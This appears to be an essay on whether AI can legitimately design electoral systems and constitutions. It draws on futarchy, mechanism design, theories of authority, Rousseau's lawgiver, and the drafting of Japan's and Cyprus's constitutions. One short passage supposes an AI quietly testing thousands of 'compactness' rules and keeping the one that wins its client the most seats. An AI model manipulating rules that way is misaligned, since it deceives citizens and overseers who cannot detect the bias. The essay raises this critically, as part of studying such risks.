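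Betting markets are attractive because people who know something can profit from it, and people who are only guessing lose money. Hanson's web page *Futarchy* cites Hewlett-Packard, where betting markets consistently beat the official forecasts of printer sales. National welfare is a much harder case, because a company knows its printer sales within months and nobody disputes how to measure them.

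A party that would gain seats under the new system could manipulate the first market by buying the contract to push up its price. Hanson answers that this would give other traders a reason to push the price back down, because if the contract is really worth $55, anybody can profit by selling it at $62. In laboratory markets that he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders who were paid to distort prices did not make them less accurate. But this defence requires enough informed people with enough money to trade against the manipulator, and a party fighting for its survival might be willing to lose more than they can stake.

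A subtler objection is that conditional prices show correlation, while a government needs to know about causation. Suppose the new electoral system has no effect on welfare. The economy is equally likely to boom, giving a welfare score of 70, or slump, giving a score of 50. The markets only advise parliament, which would adopt the system in 80 percent of booms but only 20 percent of slumps, because governments are more willing to reform when they are confident. A well-informed trader will value the contract at $66 if parliament adopts the system (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50) and at $54 if it doesn't. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but comparing them would wrongly suggest that the system raises welfare by 12 points.

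If the decision depends only on prices, parliament has no such discretion. The bias can still return if news arrives between the trades and the decision, or if the people deciding know something the traders don't. Defenders of futarchy therefore suggest letting insiders trade until the decision is made, so that prices reflect what they know. A stronger remedy is to decide a small share of proposals at random and cancel all bets on the rest, because a random decision reveals nothing about the economy. For an electoral system, that would mean occasionally adopting it by lottery.

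Then somebody has to define welfare. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson wants the agencies that measure it to have enough overlap and monitoring to deter most corruption, and wants courts to be able to strike down some changes to the definition. The definition can include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a country could in principle lower its own welfare score for silencing a region. But when the committee members gave the AI its two goals, they had no answers to questions like how many points to deduct for the regional party's loss of nine seats. They might work out the answers only by arguing over an actual draft. The economist Tyler Cowen objects to futarchy on similar grounds, because he doesn't think values and beliefs can be separated so easily.

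Online organisations that hold cryptocurrency have tried futarchy on a small scale. In 2025 one of them, Optimism, awarded grants of its own tokens to five projects picked by conditional markets. Participants forecast how much each project's deposits would grow if it received a grant, and the forecasts proved much too high. Play money may have been partly to blame, since participants lost no real money when they were wrong. Picking the highest forecasts also tends to select the most exaggerated ones. Because Optimism counted deposits in dollars, participants were also partly betting on cryptocurrency prices. Another organisation, MetaDAO, uses real money and adopts a proposal if its own token trades sufficiently higher in the market for adoption than in the market for rejection. Token holders can mostly agree that they want the token's price to rise, but citizens have no comparable number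 to agree on, which limits how much a government can learn from MetaDAO.

### What the model leaves out

Futarchy at least keeps the choice of goal in public view. With other mechanisms, the goal can disappear into the mathematics. Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, examines how economists helped Boston redesign the algorithm that assigns children to public schools. Under the old system, a school took the families who had ranked it first before it considered anyone else. Parents who understood this avoided naming a popular school they might not get, and parents who didn't could lose their second choice as well. The new algorithm made it safe to rank schools honestly. (This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because the economists assumed that each family cares only about its own child's place, which rules out most of the preferences the theorem allows.)

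Hitzig draws on the distinction between ideal theory, which describes a just society, and non-ideal theory, which deals with societies that are not just. She argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory into practice where its assumptions don't hold. Economists then optimise for something other than what policymakers want, a mismatch she calls the normative gap. For example, a mother in Boston whose neighbourhood has no good school may object to the schools themselves rather than to how the algorithm treated her rankings. If officials reply that the assignment is provably fair, they don't address her complaint. Hitzig fears that mechanism design can in this way block criticism and obscure the political issues.

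No assignment rule can create good schools, and letting parents state their true preferences without risk was a real improvement for those who had no time to learn how to game the system. So the criticism applies more to the claims people make for an algorithm than to the algorithm itself. An AI designer that took Hitzig seriously would list the injustices that would remain even if its mechanism worked perfectly.

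*Design choices* (Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan, 2021) is about who the design serves. It begins with an auction devised by the economist William Vickrey, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $10,000 to one collector and $8,000 to the next, the first can safely bid $10,000, because she will pay only $8,000. Bidding less could lose her the painting and would never lower the price. Economists admire this auction because the seller can find the bidder who values the painting most without knowing anything about the bidders.

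Online platforms do know a lot about the bidders. Viljoen and colleagues describe how Google sells advertising through auctions descended from Vickrey's and can use past bids to set a minimum price. If the seller of the painting had learned from earlier sales to set a minimum of $9,500, the collector's honesty would cost her $1,500. The auction would look the same, but most of the benefit would go to the designer. Viljoen and colleagues argue that platforms still rely on the prestige of a theory about free choice and social welfare while using its methods to gain information and control.

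Although a government differs from an advertising company, a governing party also has its own interests. An electoral system that an AI kept adjusting using data about voters would give whoever controlled the AI a similar advantage. The critique raises three questions about any AI that designs institutions: what does it know about the people under its rules, do they know as much about it, and who benefits from the difference?

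### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

Weyl has become a sharp critic of his own field. *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) defines technocracy as the view that most policy should be left to experts trained in formal methods of optimising social outcomes. Such experts may accept that the public should judge the final results, but Weyl objects that this is too late, because a disaster has to happen before anybody can correct the model. Every formal model leaves something out, and what it leaves out tends to reflect the limited experience of the people who built it. Weyl also wrote about the failings of *Radical Markets* in *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (2020).

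Weyl also points out that experts communicate with one another by writing papers and arguing in seminars, not through votes, bets and "likes", because they know that numbers can't express everything they need to say. Yet they expect the public to make do with numbers. The same criticism applies to Democratic AI, since its players could only vote.

Weyl wants designers to balance optimality (performance within the model) against fidelity (how well the model captures the world) and legibility (how well people outside the profession can understand the design, so that they can criticise it, reuse it and combine it with other ideas). Improving one often makes another worse, as when a more realistic model becomes too complicated to follow. He would accept a small loss of legibility for a large gain elsewhere, provided the public could soon catch up. He applies the same standard to AI. He thinks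 that trying to build a powerful AI with good goals is like trying to make sure that a brilliant dictator is kind, and that it is better to prevent anyone from having so much power.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that formal rules are restrictive on purpose. Politicians who draw electoral districts by judgement often draw strange shapes that their own party narrowly wins. A short program that divides a state into compact polygons may be slightly biased too, but it can't favour a party nearly as precisely, and anyone can inspect it. Elections similarly work because officials compare vote totals instead of judging which side is wiser. Alexander adds that experts have imposed good policies, such as vaccination and school desegregation in the United States, on hostile populations.

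Replying in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl concedes that he knew too little about some of the people he had criticised. He says he does not oppose mechanisms, which he has designed throughout his career, but wants designers to win support for them by explaining them to people who think differently. He objects that desegregation followed decades of activism by the communities concerned, and that to most people democracy means more than counting one vote per person.

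Alexander's best argument is that people can check a rule in a way they can't check somebody's intuition. This is an argument for legibility, so it applies well to a short program that draws polygons, but poorly to a trained neural network or a statute so long that only another AI will read all of it.

AI also weakens Alexander's claim that a simple rule can only be so biased. He assumes that a designer picks a neutral-looking rule and accepts whatever slight bias comes with it. An AI could test ten thousand definitions of "compact", all short and reasonable, and keep the one that gives its client the most seats. Inspecting the winning rule would reveal nothing wrong, so the public would also need to see the rejected rules and the score used to compare them. Alexander could fairly ask in return whether a committee of politicians using its own judgement would do any better.

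### What a computer can settle

Once people have agreed on what they want from a rule, much technical work remains, and a lot of it suits computers. For example, a computer can check whether a rule has a stated property, such as that no voter ever gains by lying. With three voters and three options, and with ties allowed, each voter has 13 possible rankings, which makes 13³ or 2,197 combinations. A computer can go through all of them and either confirm the property or produce a set of ballots where a voter gains by lying. Larger cases need a general proof, which software can also check. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin (2009) proved Arrow's theorem by showing that if it holds for two voters and three options, it holds for all larger numbers, and then having a computer verify the small case.

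Searching for rules is harder than checking them. Even for those 2,197 combinations, the number of ways to assign one of three winners to each has more than a thousand digits. No computer could list them all, so a search needs criteria to guide it, and choosing the criteria again requires value judgements. An AI can make those judgements easier to see. For the deadlocked parliament, it could calculate how many voters would go unrepresented at each threshold from 0 to 7 percent, and how likely a government would be to form. The committee would then choose a threshold with those trade-offs in view.

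In *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, Staunæs (2026) proposes ranking systems of government by a strict order of goals, instead of a single score that trades them against each other. A system must first keep the ecological, technical and social foundations of life above a minimum. Among systems that do, the more contestable one always counts as more democratic, however well a rival performs in other respects. Software could easily apply this order if somebody could measure contestability. But the order is also a value judgement, and a person who would accept slightly less contestability for much less poverty has no reason to adopt it.

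A verified property can also differ from what people thought they were getting. Michael Morreau's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions and always copies the person next to him. Whatever Zelig prefers, at least two of the three prefer it, so he is always on the winning side and meets Arrow's definition of a dictator. A program checking this committee for dictators would correctly report that it has one, but someone who knew the members would have to explain that Zelig has the least power of the three.

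## Can good results alone make an AI's design legitimate?

Suppose the committee in the deadlocked parliament makes every value judgement itself. It decides how much proportionality to give up for stable government, sets the threshold accordingly, and asks the AI only which electoral system would best achieve this. Suppose also that the AI predicts the effects of electoral systems better than any human drafter. On a purely instrumental view of legitimacy, these conditions may be enough to give the new system a right to govern.

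### The case for results

Joseph Raz's service conception of authority answers a challenge from the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. Wolff thought that people have a duty to act on their own moral judgement, so they should never do something merely because an authority commands it. Raz replied that people sometimes do what they ought to do more reliably by obeying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that, for Raz, an authority is legitimate for a particular person if treating its directives as binding helps her do what she already has reason to do.

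Taxpayers, for example, already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, but hardly anyone can work out alone what that share is. If a tax office can, a citizen who pays what it asks will come closer to her fair share than she would by calculating it herself. Raz adds that the office's directive should replace her own calculation. If she averaged the office's figure with her own less accurate one, she would lose part of the benefit.

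Most citizens have reason to support fair and workable elections, and few can judge how an electoral threshold interacts with list seats. An AI that judges this better seems to pass Raz's test easily. But Raz also thinks that political authorities are legitimate largely because they can coordinate people, and an unadopted draft can't do that, however good it is. A parliament that adopts the draft can coordinate people because they expect one another to follow its laws. On Raz's theory, then, the parliament would probably be the authority, and the AI's skill would be one reason to follow what the parliament enacts.

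Richard Arneson defends the instrumental view more directly. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he says that an instrumentalist favours whichever political system would have the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. In *Debate*, he agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic, but only because democracy produces better consequences over time than any feasible alternative. By this standard, a system with miserable results can still be the best choice if every other system would do worse. An AI-drafted constitution would therefore only have to produce better consequences than the other drafts and the existing law.

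For Arneson, the consequences that matter can include how equally people live together. He imagines a Northern Ireland, perhaps close to the real one of the mid-twentieth century, where Catholics can vote and speak freely but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them. Catholics there are not treated as equals even though they have equal votes. A minority in that position might reasonably prefer a constitution written by an impartial AI to one written by the majority.

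The philosopher Jason Brennan told FEE, a libertarian foundation, that democracy is just a means and that "if we can find a better hammer, we should use it." Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to those who know more, and compares voters to a jury. A defendant should not have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence. Like jurors, voters impose their decisions by force on people who cannot opt out, so Brennan thinks the people governed have a right to competent decisions. If he is right, citizens could reasonably object to a government that let party officials improvise an electoral law when a reliably better drafter was available.

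### Advice and authority

Raz's test is too permissive, because ordinary good advice can pass it. Stephen Darwall describes a client who would make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions than by using her own judgement. The adviser still has no standing to demand obedience, and the client does not wrong the adviser by investing elsewhere. Raz can reply that nobody has to pursue wealth, so the adviser's recommendations apply only if the client wants it. This reply works less well for electoral law, because citizens have a duty to support fair institutions whether or not they want to.

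In Thomas Christiano's example, George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is so incompetent that he will slow production more than anybody else they could hire. George does best by following their orders, yet it would be perverse to conclude that the Nazis have authority over him. The regional party's voters could be in a similar position. Boycotting the new electoral system might leave them with no seats, so they have good reason to comply, but they would have the same reason to comply with a rigged system.

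Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz's test cannot deny legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this objection as stronger than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many readers found his account implausible, and he modifies parts of it.

Raz's theory offers some protection against the dictator. His test applies person by person and subject by subject, so an authority on vaccines isn't automatically an authority on schools. He also accepts that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alf, who should choose his own friends even if government psychologists would choose better ones. It is hard to say whether a constitution is more like a friendship or a traffic rule. People don't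 usually need to have chosen which side of the road they drive on, but many would mind having no say in who governs them.

For an authority to be legitimate, people must also be able to tell that it is good at its job. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani) examines Raz's condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. An AI could be the best constitutional designer in the world and still fail this condition if people had no reliable way to judge its legitimacy.

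### Estlund's objection

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) bases his case against rule by experts on what people can reasonably doubt. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which decisions those are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

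Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires a justification for its authority that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Without that restriction, a Nazi could veto any principle of equality. But a view can be qualified without being true. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, even if a group does consist of the wisest people in the country, others may reasonably doubt it.

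Such doubts about an AI are easy to imagine. A voter in the regional party's heartland may suspect that a model built by a company in the capital reflects assumptions common there. She could still have a qualified objection even if she is wrong.

Brennan thinks the expert/boss charge does not apply to his view. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that expertise is not a sufficient reason to give one person power over another, and claims only that ignorant or irrational people should not have such power. But somebody still has to decide who is incompetent, and qualified people will disagree about that too. His argument also does little to support giving an AI the job, because a reason to dismiss a bad drafter is not by itself a reason to appoint a particular replacement.

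*Estlund on Epistocracy*, by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, doubts that Estlund has ruled out every form of epistocracy, but offers a different argument against giving experts more authority. The options available may depend on who is choosing. The regional party might accept fewer seats in return for control over its schools, but only in a bargain with politicians it will have to deal with again. An AI that picked the best system available to it could then do worse than ordinary politicians who picked the second-best system from a better set of options.

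### What a track record could prove

Estlund's objection depends on disagreement about who the experts are, and an AI could reduce that disagreement. Political experts rarely track how accurate their predictions are. An AI can publish dated forecasts on thousands of questions, and anybody can count how often the events it called 80 percent likely happened. After a long enough run of accurate forecasts, doubting its skill at those questions would be like doubting a table of eclipses. On matters of prediction, I think such a record would answer his objection, or come close.

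The questions in such tests usually have answers within weeks or months. On ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language models in autumn 2025, though the gap was closing and models have improved much since. But even beating every other forecaster on next month's elections would be little evidence that a model can predict a constitution's effects over thirty years.

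An AI's track record on constitutions would take far too long to build. Suppose the AI gives a new electoral system an 85 percent chance of producing a government within sixty days, while a sceptical political scientist says 60 percent. A citizen finds the two forecasts equally credible, and after the first election a government forms in time. Both forecasters considered this likely, so her confidence in the AI's figure should rise only from 50 to 59 percent (0.85 divided by 0.85 + 0.60). Five successes in a row would bring it to 85 percent, which takes about two decades if elections are held every four years. This calculation also assumes that each election is an independent test, although many of the same parties and leaders compete each time. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted less than twenty years on average.

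Other countries provide limited evidence. New Zealand replaced single-member districts with a mixed system in the 1990s, including a 5 percent threshold much like the one in the AI's proposal. Seats matched votes far better afterwards, but the first government under the new system took about two months to form and broke up within two years. Whether the reform worked depends on which of these results a person cares about. The case is also a poor guide for the deadlocked parliament, because New Zealand's old system had usually produced single-party majorities.

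Nobody can assign constitutions to countries at random. Countries tend to write new ones after wars, revolutions or financial collapse, so a comparison between countries that reformed and countries that didn't will partly measure the effects of the crisis. Researchers can compare similar countries that made different choices, but there are so few cases that two careful researchers can easily reach opposite conclusions.

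There may not even be an agreed fact about which results are good. Crooked Timber's *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013) finds a tension in the work of Jack Knight and James Johnson, who tie political obligation to whether democratic institutions work effectively. They also think it deeply implausible that political disputes generally have a right answer independent of the procedure. If they are right, it's hard to see how anyone could establish that the institutions had chosen well. Bennett's *Democracy and its relationship with the market* (2017) tries to avoid this problem by judging political systems impartially between conceptions of justice. In practice, he favours systems that give decision-makers knowledge and moral motivation. People with different politics might agree on that standard, but a forecasting record is evidence only of knowledge, not of moral motivation.

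Even perfect predictions would not settle which goals an institution should serve. An AI might correctly forecast every effect of a 5 percent electoral threshold, including how many voters it would leave unrepresented. No later event could show that stable government was worth that many unrepresented voters. Researchers could test whether an AI's moral judgements are consistent, or whether people agree with them on reflection, but agreement would not show that the judgements are accurate.

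Relying on an expert also takes some skill. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority compensates for people's own unreliability, so it is justified only if people aren't about as unreliable when they try to obey the expert. Citizens who cannot compare electoral systems may be no better at choosing between two AIs that recommend different ones, or at recognizing questions that neither AI is good at answering.

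### Better than a coin flip

Estlund still thinks knowledge matters, because if fairness were enough, a coin flip would do. His position, epistemic proceduralism, requires a procedure to be acceptable from every qualified point of view and recognizable from each of them as better than chance. On this account, democracy has authority because it is better at reaching good decisions than any other procedure that passes the acceptability test.

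Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a convict is innocent still has a duty, within limits, not to unlock the cell. The duty comes from the trial, even if the verdict is wrong. But the trial creates this duty partly because evidence and cross-examination make correct verdicts more likely. If the court had tossed a coin, the jailer would have little reason to respect the result. Estlund similarly thinks that a democratic law can bind people even when it is mistaken, and that the law keeps its authority even when a more accurate source of advice is available.

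Estlund's standard leaves more room for AI than his attack on rule by experts suggests. Suppose every qualified person comes to accept that an AI forecasts the effects of electoral laws well. Requiring parliament to consult it before voting would then be a better procedure than having no such requirement, and just as acceptable, so Estlund's standard should favor it. He would object only if the AI's recommendation replaced the vote.

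Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* that inclusive groups have considerable wisdom because a group's success depends heavily on how differently its members think. The ablest individuals tend to get stuck at the same points, while a more varied group includes someone who sees a way forward. Since nobody knows which experiences future political problems will require, she concludes that the group should include everyone, or a random sample if that would be too many people.

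She also draws on the jury theorem, which Condorcet proved in 1785. If each of 1,001 voters has an independent 55 percent chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will choose it more than 99.9 percent of the time. If each has a 45 percent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Estlund sees fatal obstacles to applying the theorem to democracy. Voters read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so their mistakes are far from independent. The argument from diversity works best when the members can recognise a better solution once someone has found it, but the regional party and its rivals may understand the new electoral system equally well and still disagree about whether it is an improvement.

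Still, Landemore's argument points to a weakness in AI designers. Asking one model the same question a thousand times does not produce independent opinions, and different models trained on similar text may miss the same things. People who live under a law know things about it that nobody has written down. An AI could ask them, but then the quality of its design would come partly from their participation.

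In *The Power of the Multitude*, Bagg is sceptical of defences of democracy like Landemore's, which he says rest largely on analogies and formal results. He finds the critics of voters' competence more convincing so far. But he offers another instrumental defence, that elections and universal suffrage make it harder for an elite to capture the state. If he is right, citizens would have a reason to keep control of an AI even if it knew more than all of them together. Even if they were poor judges of electoral formulas, they might be the only people with a reliable interest in preventing somebody from rigging one.

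### The magical decision box

The most sustained defence of political rule by AI, Sætra's (2020) *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, deliberately assumes away most of these doubts about evidence. Sætra imagines a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In this scenario, rigorous tests have shown that the box beats human experts, but nobody can work out how. Sætra argues that a society should use it, because a society should first settle its fundamental values and then adopt the policies that serve them best, and in some areas AI is better at finding those policies.

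He considers objections about legitimacy, transparency, accountability, the morality of machines and people's need for political activity. He often replies by pointing to how little the present system offers. Most citizens take no part in making policy today, and politicians already rely on economists whose calculations they cannot follow. Under an AI technocracy, he argues, citizens would be as free as they are now to debate the direction of society, and just as excluded from the details. He suggests that a human council could supervise the machine, or the law could hold its producers responsible.

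Sætra calls the defence shallow partly because it does not examine every objection, and he says little about bias or discrimination. The defence also requires people to keep democratic control over society's goals, with oversight and a backup in case the system fails. He notes that Covid-19 disrupted many systems that had learned from normal behaviour. He also admits that technical questions are political too, which makes his division between values and policies harder to defend. Later, in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that government always contains some technocracy but that we should be wary of going "all out".

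His conditions are easier to meet for tax policy than for constitutions. The people's representatives can change the box's goals if it sets a bad tax rate, but if it designs the electoral system, it helps determine who those representatives are. A flaw that favoured one party could also give that party an advantage on the council meant to find it. A backup would have to be independent of the AI's design, such as a rule that restores the old electoral law unless voters renew the new one.

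### Algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, even if humans still hold every office. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Since he thinks legitimacy depends on procedures as well as outcomes, better results do not automatically make up for that loss.

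Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. The system wastes less room and fills orders faster. Everyone understands its purpose, but workers can't find anything without the software. A constitution could end up like this if an AI wrote hundreds of interlocking provisions and parliament had to ask the AI what each proposed change would do. Politicians might then be unable to reform elections without the AI, even if it played no part in running them.

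Danaher doesn't recommend sabotage, since algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed office would miss. Tal Zarsky argues that automated decisions can also protect minorities from the hidden biases of officials. Danaher replies that programmers can build the same biases into software, but he accepts that careful design might reduce them. He is still pessimistic about keeping good results, fairness and participation all at once.

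*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes his diagnosis, arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. It adds that algorithmic decision-makers may not have the duties that human rulers have. This is a serious argument when an AI itself governs, but it is less helpful when an AI only drafts an electoral law. The members of parliament who adopt the law are still human rulers, and they owe the regional party's voters an explanation for the nine lost seats.

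## Does it matter who drafts a constitution?

A constitution is even harder to correct than an electoral law, because it creates the parliament itself and usually makes itself difficult to amend. Political thinkers argued about who should write constitutions long before AI existed, and one of the most famous thought an outsider should do it.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

Rousseau believed that only the people as a whole can make laws that bind them, but he doubted that they could write good ones. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he says that a people always wants what is good for it but often can't see what that is. He argues that citizens learn to care about the common interest by living under good institutions, but the citizens of a new nation would already need to care about it to create those institutions. His solution is the lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who writes the fundamental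 laws and has no other role in the state.

Rousseau's chapter on the legislator, titled *The Legislator* in the Standard Ebooks edition, begins with requirements that no human could meet. The ideal legislator would be a "superior intelligence" that saw all human passions without feeling any of them. It would know human nature thoroughly without sharing it, and would care about our happiness although its own did not depend on us. "It would take gods to give men laws," Rousseau concludes. An advanced AI fits parts of this description uncomfortably well, but it falls short on independence because the company that runs it needs customers.

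Rousseau gives the lawgiver no power. The lawgiver proposes laws, and only the people can enact them. He thought that someone who commanded both the citizens and the laws would write laws that served his own passions. His model is Lycurgus, who according to legend gave up the throne of Sparta before writing its laws. Rousseau also approves of the Greek cities that asked foreigners to write theirs. His cautionary example is the decemvirs, ten men who governed Rome while they drew up its laws and became tyrants. He adds that the people cannot give away their right to make law, even if they want to.

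Rousseau's lawgiver can't use force, and people with no political experience won't follow his reasoning. The great lawgivers therefore claimed that their laws came from the gods. Rousseau saw the danger in this, since anyone can carve stone tablets, bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He thought that a fraud's institutions would soon collapse while a wise man's would last, but people have to vote on a draft before they can see whether its institutions last.

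An AI's reputation could give a constitution authority, as the oracle did. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend cabinet meetings. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), opposition politicians objected that AI-generated answers should not guide government decisions. If a government defended a whole constitution this way, it would be asking voters to trust the source because they couldn't judge the text.

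Rousseau himself worked on a constitutional plan for Corsica in 1765 and later wrote advice for Poland, as a foreigner with no power in either country. France took over Corsica before anyone could use the plan.

### Constituent power

In January 1789, just before the French Revolution, the priest Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès published *What Is the Third Estate?* He distinguished constituent power, the authority of a people to give itself a constitution, from the constituted powers that governments hold under one. He argued that a parliament is a constituted power, so it has no right to rewrite the terms on which it holds its authority. That right belongs to the nation, and no existing constitution can take it away.

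Rousseau thought that nobody could represent the people's will. Sieyès disagreed. He thought a few specially chosen representatives could exercise constituent power on the nation's behalf, as long as the nation had given them the task. If he is right, a drafter needs no constituent power of its own. A clerk, a foreign professor and an AI all lack it, but each can write for somebody who has it.

It is hard to say when a convention has really decided what is in its constitution. If it argues for months about the powers of the president and then asks an AI to put its conclusions into legal language, the convention has made the constitution. If the AI instead delivers 200 finished articles and the convention has a week to consider them, the convention has decided little more than whether to accept them.

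Sieyès's distinction also raises a problem for the deadlocked parliament, whose members would be changing the rules by which they hold their seats. Many countries allow this by ordinary law, but Sieyès would have wanted a separate body to do it.

### Japan, 1946

Few drafters have had a weaker claim to constituent power than the Americans who wrote Japan's constitution. After Japan surrendered in 1945, General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the Allied occupation, told the Japanese government to revise the constitution of 1889. A committee under the minister Matsumoto Jōji prepared proposals that kept most of the emperor's formal authority. A newspaper published one of the committee's drafts on 1 February 1946, and within days MacArthur ordered his own staff to write a replacement.

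About two dozen Americans on General MacArthur's staff drafted a constitution for Japan in little more than a week in February 1946. Several were lawyers, but none was a specialist in constitutional law. Beate Sirota, who was 22 and had grown up in Tokyo, collected foreign constitutions from the city's libraries and drafted the articles on women's rights. The staff had also studied a proposal by a private group of Japanese scholars. On 13 February they handed their draft to Japanese ministers who had come to discuss one by Joji Matsumoto, a cabinet minister. General Courtney Whitney told them that if the cabinet refused the American draft, MacArthur was prepared to put it before the Japanese people himself.

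The Japanese changed the American draft. The cabinet negotiated the return of a second chamber, which the Americans had left out. In April voters, including women for the first time, elected a new lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Diet debated the draft from June to October. Socialist members secured a right to minimum standards of "wholesome and cultured living", and the Diet added a right to compensation for wrongful acts by officials. It also inserted a phrase into the article renouncing war that some lawyers later read as permitting forces for self-defence. The occupation authorities had to approve every amendment. The lower house passed the constitution in August by 421 votes to 8, and there was no referendum.

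Most people in Japan didn't know that Americans had drafted their postwar constitution, because the occupation's censors kept this out of the newspapers. They were in a similar position to the players in the Democratic AI experiment, who knew their referees only as "A" and "B". In a *Mainichi* newspaper poll published in May 1946, 85 percent of respondents supported the emperor's new symbolic role and 70 percent supported the renunciation of war, though the poll covered mainly educated people. The poll is evidence that many people liked the constitution's content, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted American authors.

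That test came after 1952, when the occupation ended and everyone could learn the history. The Liberal Democratic Party, which was founded in 1955 and has governed for most of the time since, made revision one of its aims, and many of its members complained that foreigners had imposed the constitution. Yet the text went more than seventy-five years without an amendment. This is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems, because the Americans' text required an amendment to win two thirds of both houses and then a referendum. Just over a third of either house can therefore protect a constitution that most people would like to change. Stronger evidence is that, for decades, parties that promised to defend the constitution won enough seats in free elections to block revision. The legal scholar David Law has called the imposed constitution a myth, arguing that the Americans imposed it mainly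 on a conservative government and that much of the public welcomed it.

### Cyprus, 1960

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution whose main terms Greece and Turkey had settled in Zurich the year before. The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot representatives. Cypriots never voted on the text, and nobody could lawfully amend its "basic articles".

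In 1961 Turkish Cypriot representatives used the separate-majority rule to block tax legislation. Two years later President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, several of which would have removed protections for the Turkish Cypriots. Turkey rejected them. Fighting broke out in December 1963, and the two communities stopped governing together.

Foreign authorship didn't cause this by itself. The communities were already in conflict, and many Greek Cypriots had fought for union with Greece rather than independence. But when the rules failed, Cypriots had no lawful way to change the most important ones. An AI that ran thousands of simulations might well have predicted the deadlock over taxes, and the negotiators in Zurich would have been wise to consider that prediction. Making the articles unamendable based on its forecast would still have been a mistake, because no simulation anticipates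 everything.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions written under foreign occupation tend to be short-lived and that Japan's is an exception. Noah Feldman, an American law professor who advised the occupation authorities in Iraq, argued in *Imposed Constitutionalism* (2005) that outsiders still press countries to accept their terms on matters such as women's equality and the place of religion, but now have to work through local negotiators. Local signatures on a draft may therefore be weak evidence of who chose its contents.

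Richard Albert, who co-edited a book on the legitimacy of imposed constitutions, has asked whether a people can consent to such a constitution afterwards. If so, a constitution may lack legitimacy at first and gain it later. Japan suggests that this is possible, at least where people can speak freely and have a lawful way to change the text. Where they lack either, their silence could just as easily mean resignation as consent. The same would apply to a constitution written by an AI.

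### Which parts of the work could an AI do?

Albert and Kevin Frazier have since written about AI. In the abstract of their article, which The Living Library published, they say that no exercise of popular sovereignty is greater than a people constituting itself. They nevertheless argue that constitutional designers should use AI for some steps, either together with people or autonomously.

The safest steps to give an AI are probably those where people can check the work and nobody's interests depend on the result. An AI could compare how sixty countries remove a president from office, or find two articles that contradict each other. Sorting public submissions is more delicate. South Africa's Constitutional Assembly received about two million in the 1990s, most of them signatures on petitions, and an AI could read them all in a day. But it would have to decide which submissions make the same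 point, and a small community's unusual complaint might be lost in a larger category.

Drafting is riskier than it seems because parties sometimes choose a vague phrase on purpose, when each can accept it only while its meaning stays open. An AI that clarified the wording might destroy the agreement. Some drafting decisions, such as who belongs to the people or which rights to put beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, are themselves exercises of constituent power. An AI can list the options for these decisions, but if it chooses among them, the people's later approval has to compensate for a much greater lack of legitimacy.

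### Constitutions that AI has written

So far, AI has written constitutions mostly as an exercise. Beau Breslin, a professor of government, and his student Prairie Gunnels had ChatGPT write seven constitutions for the United States. Each was meant to express the values of one living generation, and some were forty pages long. In The Fulcrum's *Following Jefferson*, they explain that Thomas Jefferson wanted every generation to write its own constitution.

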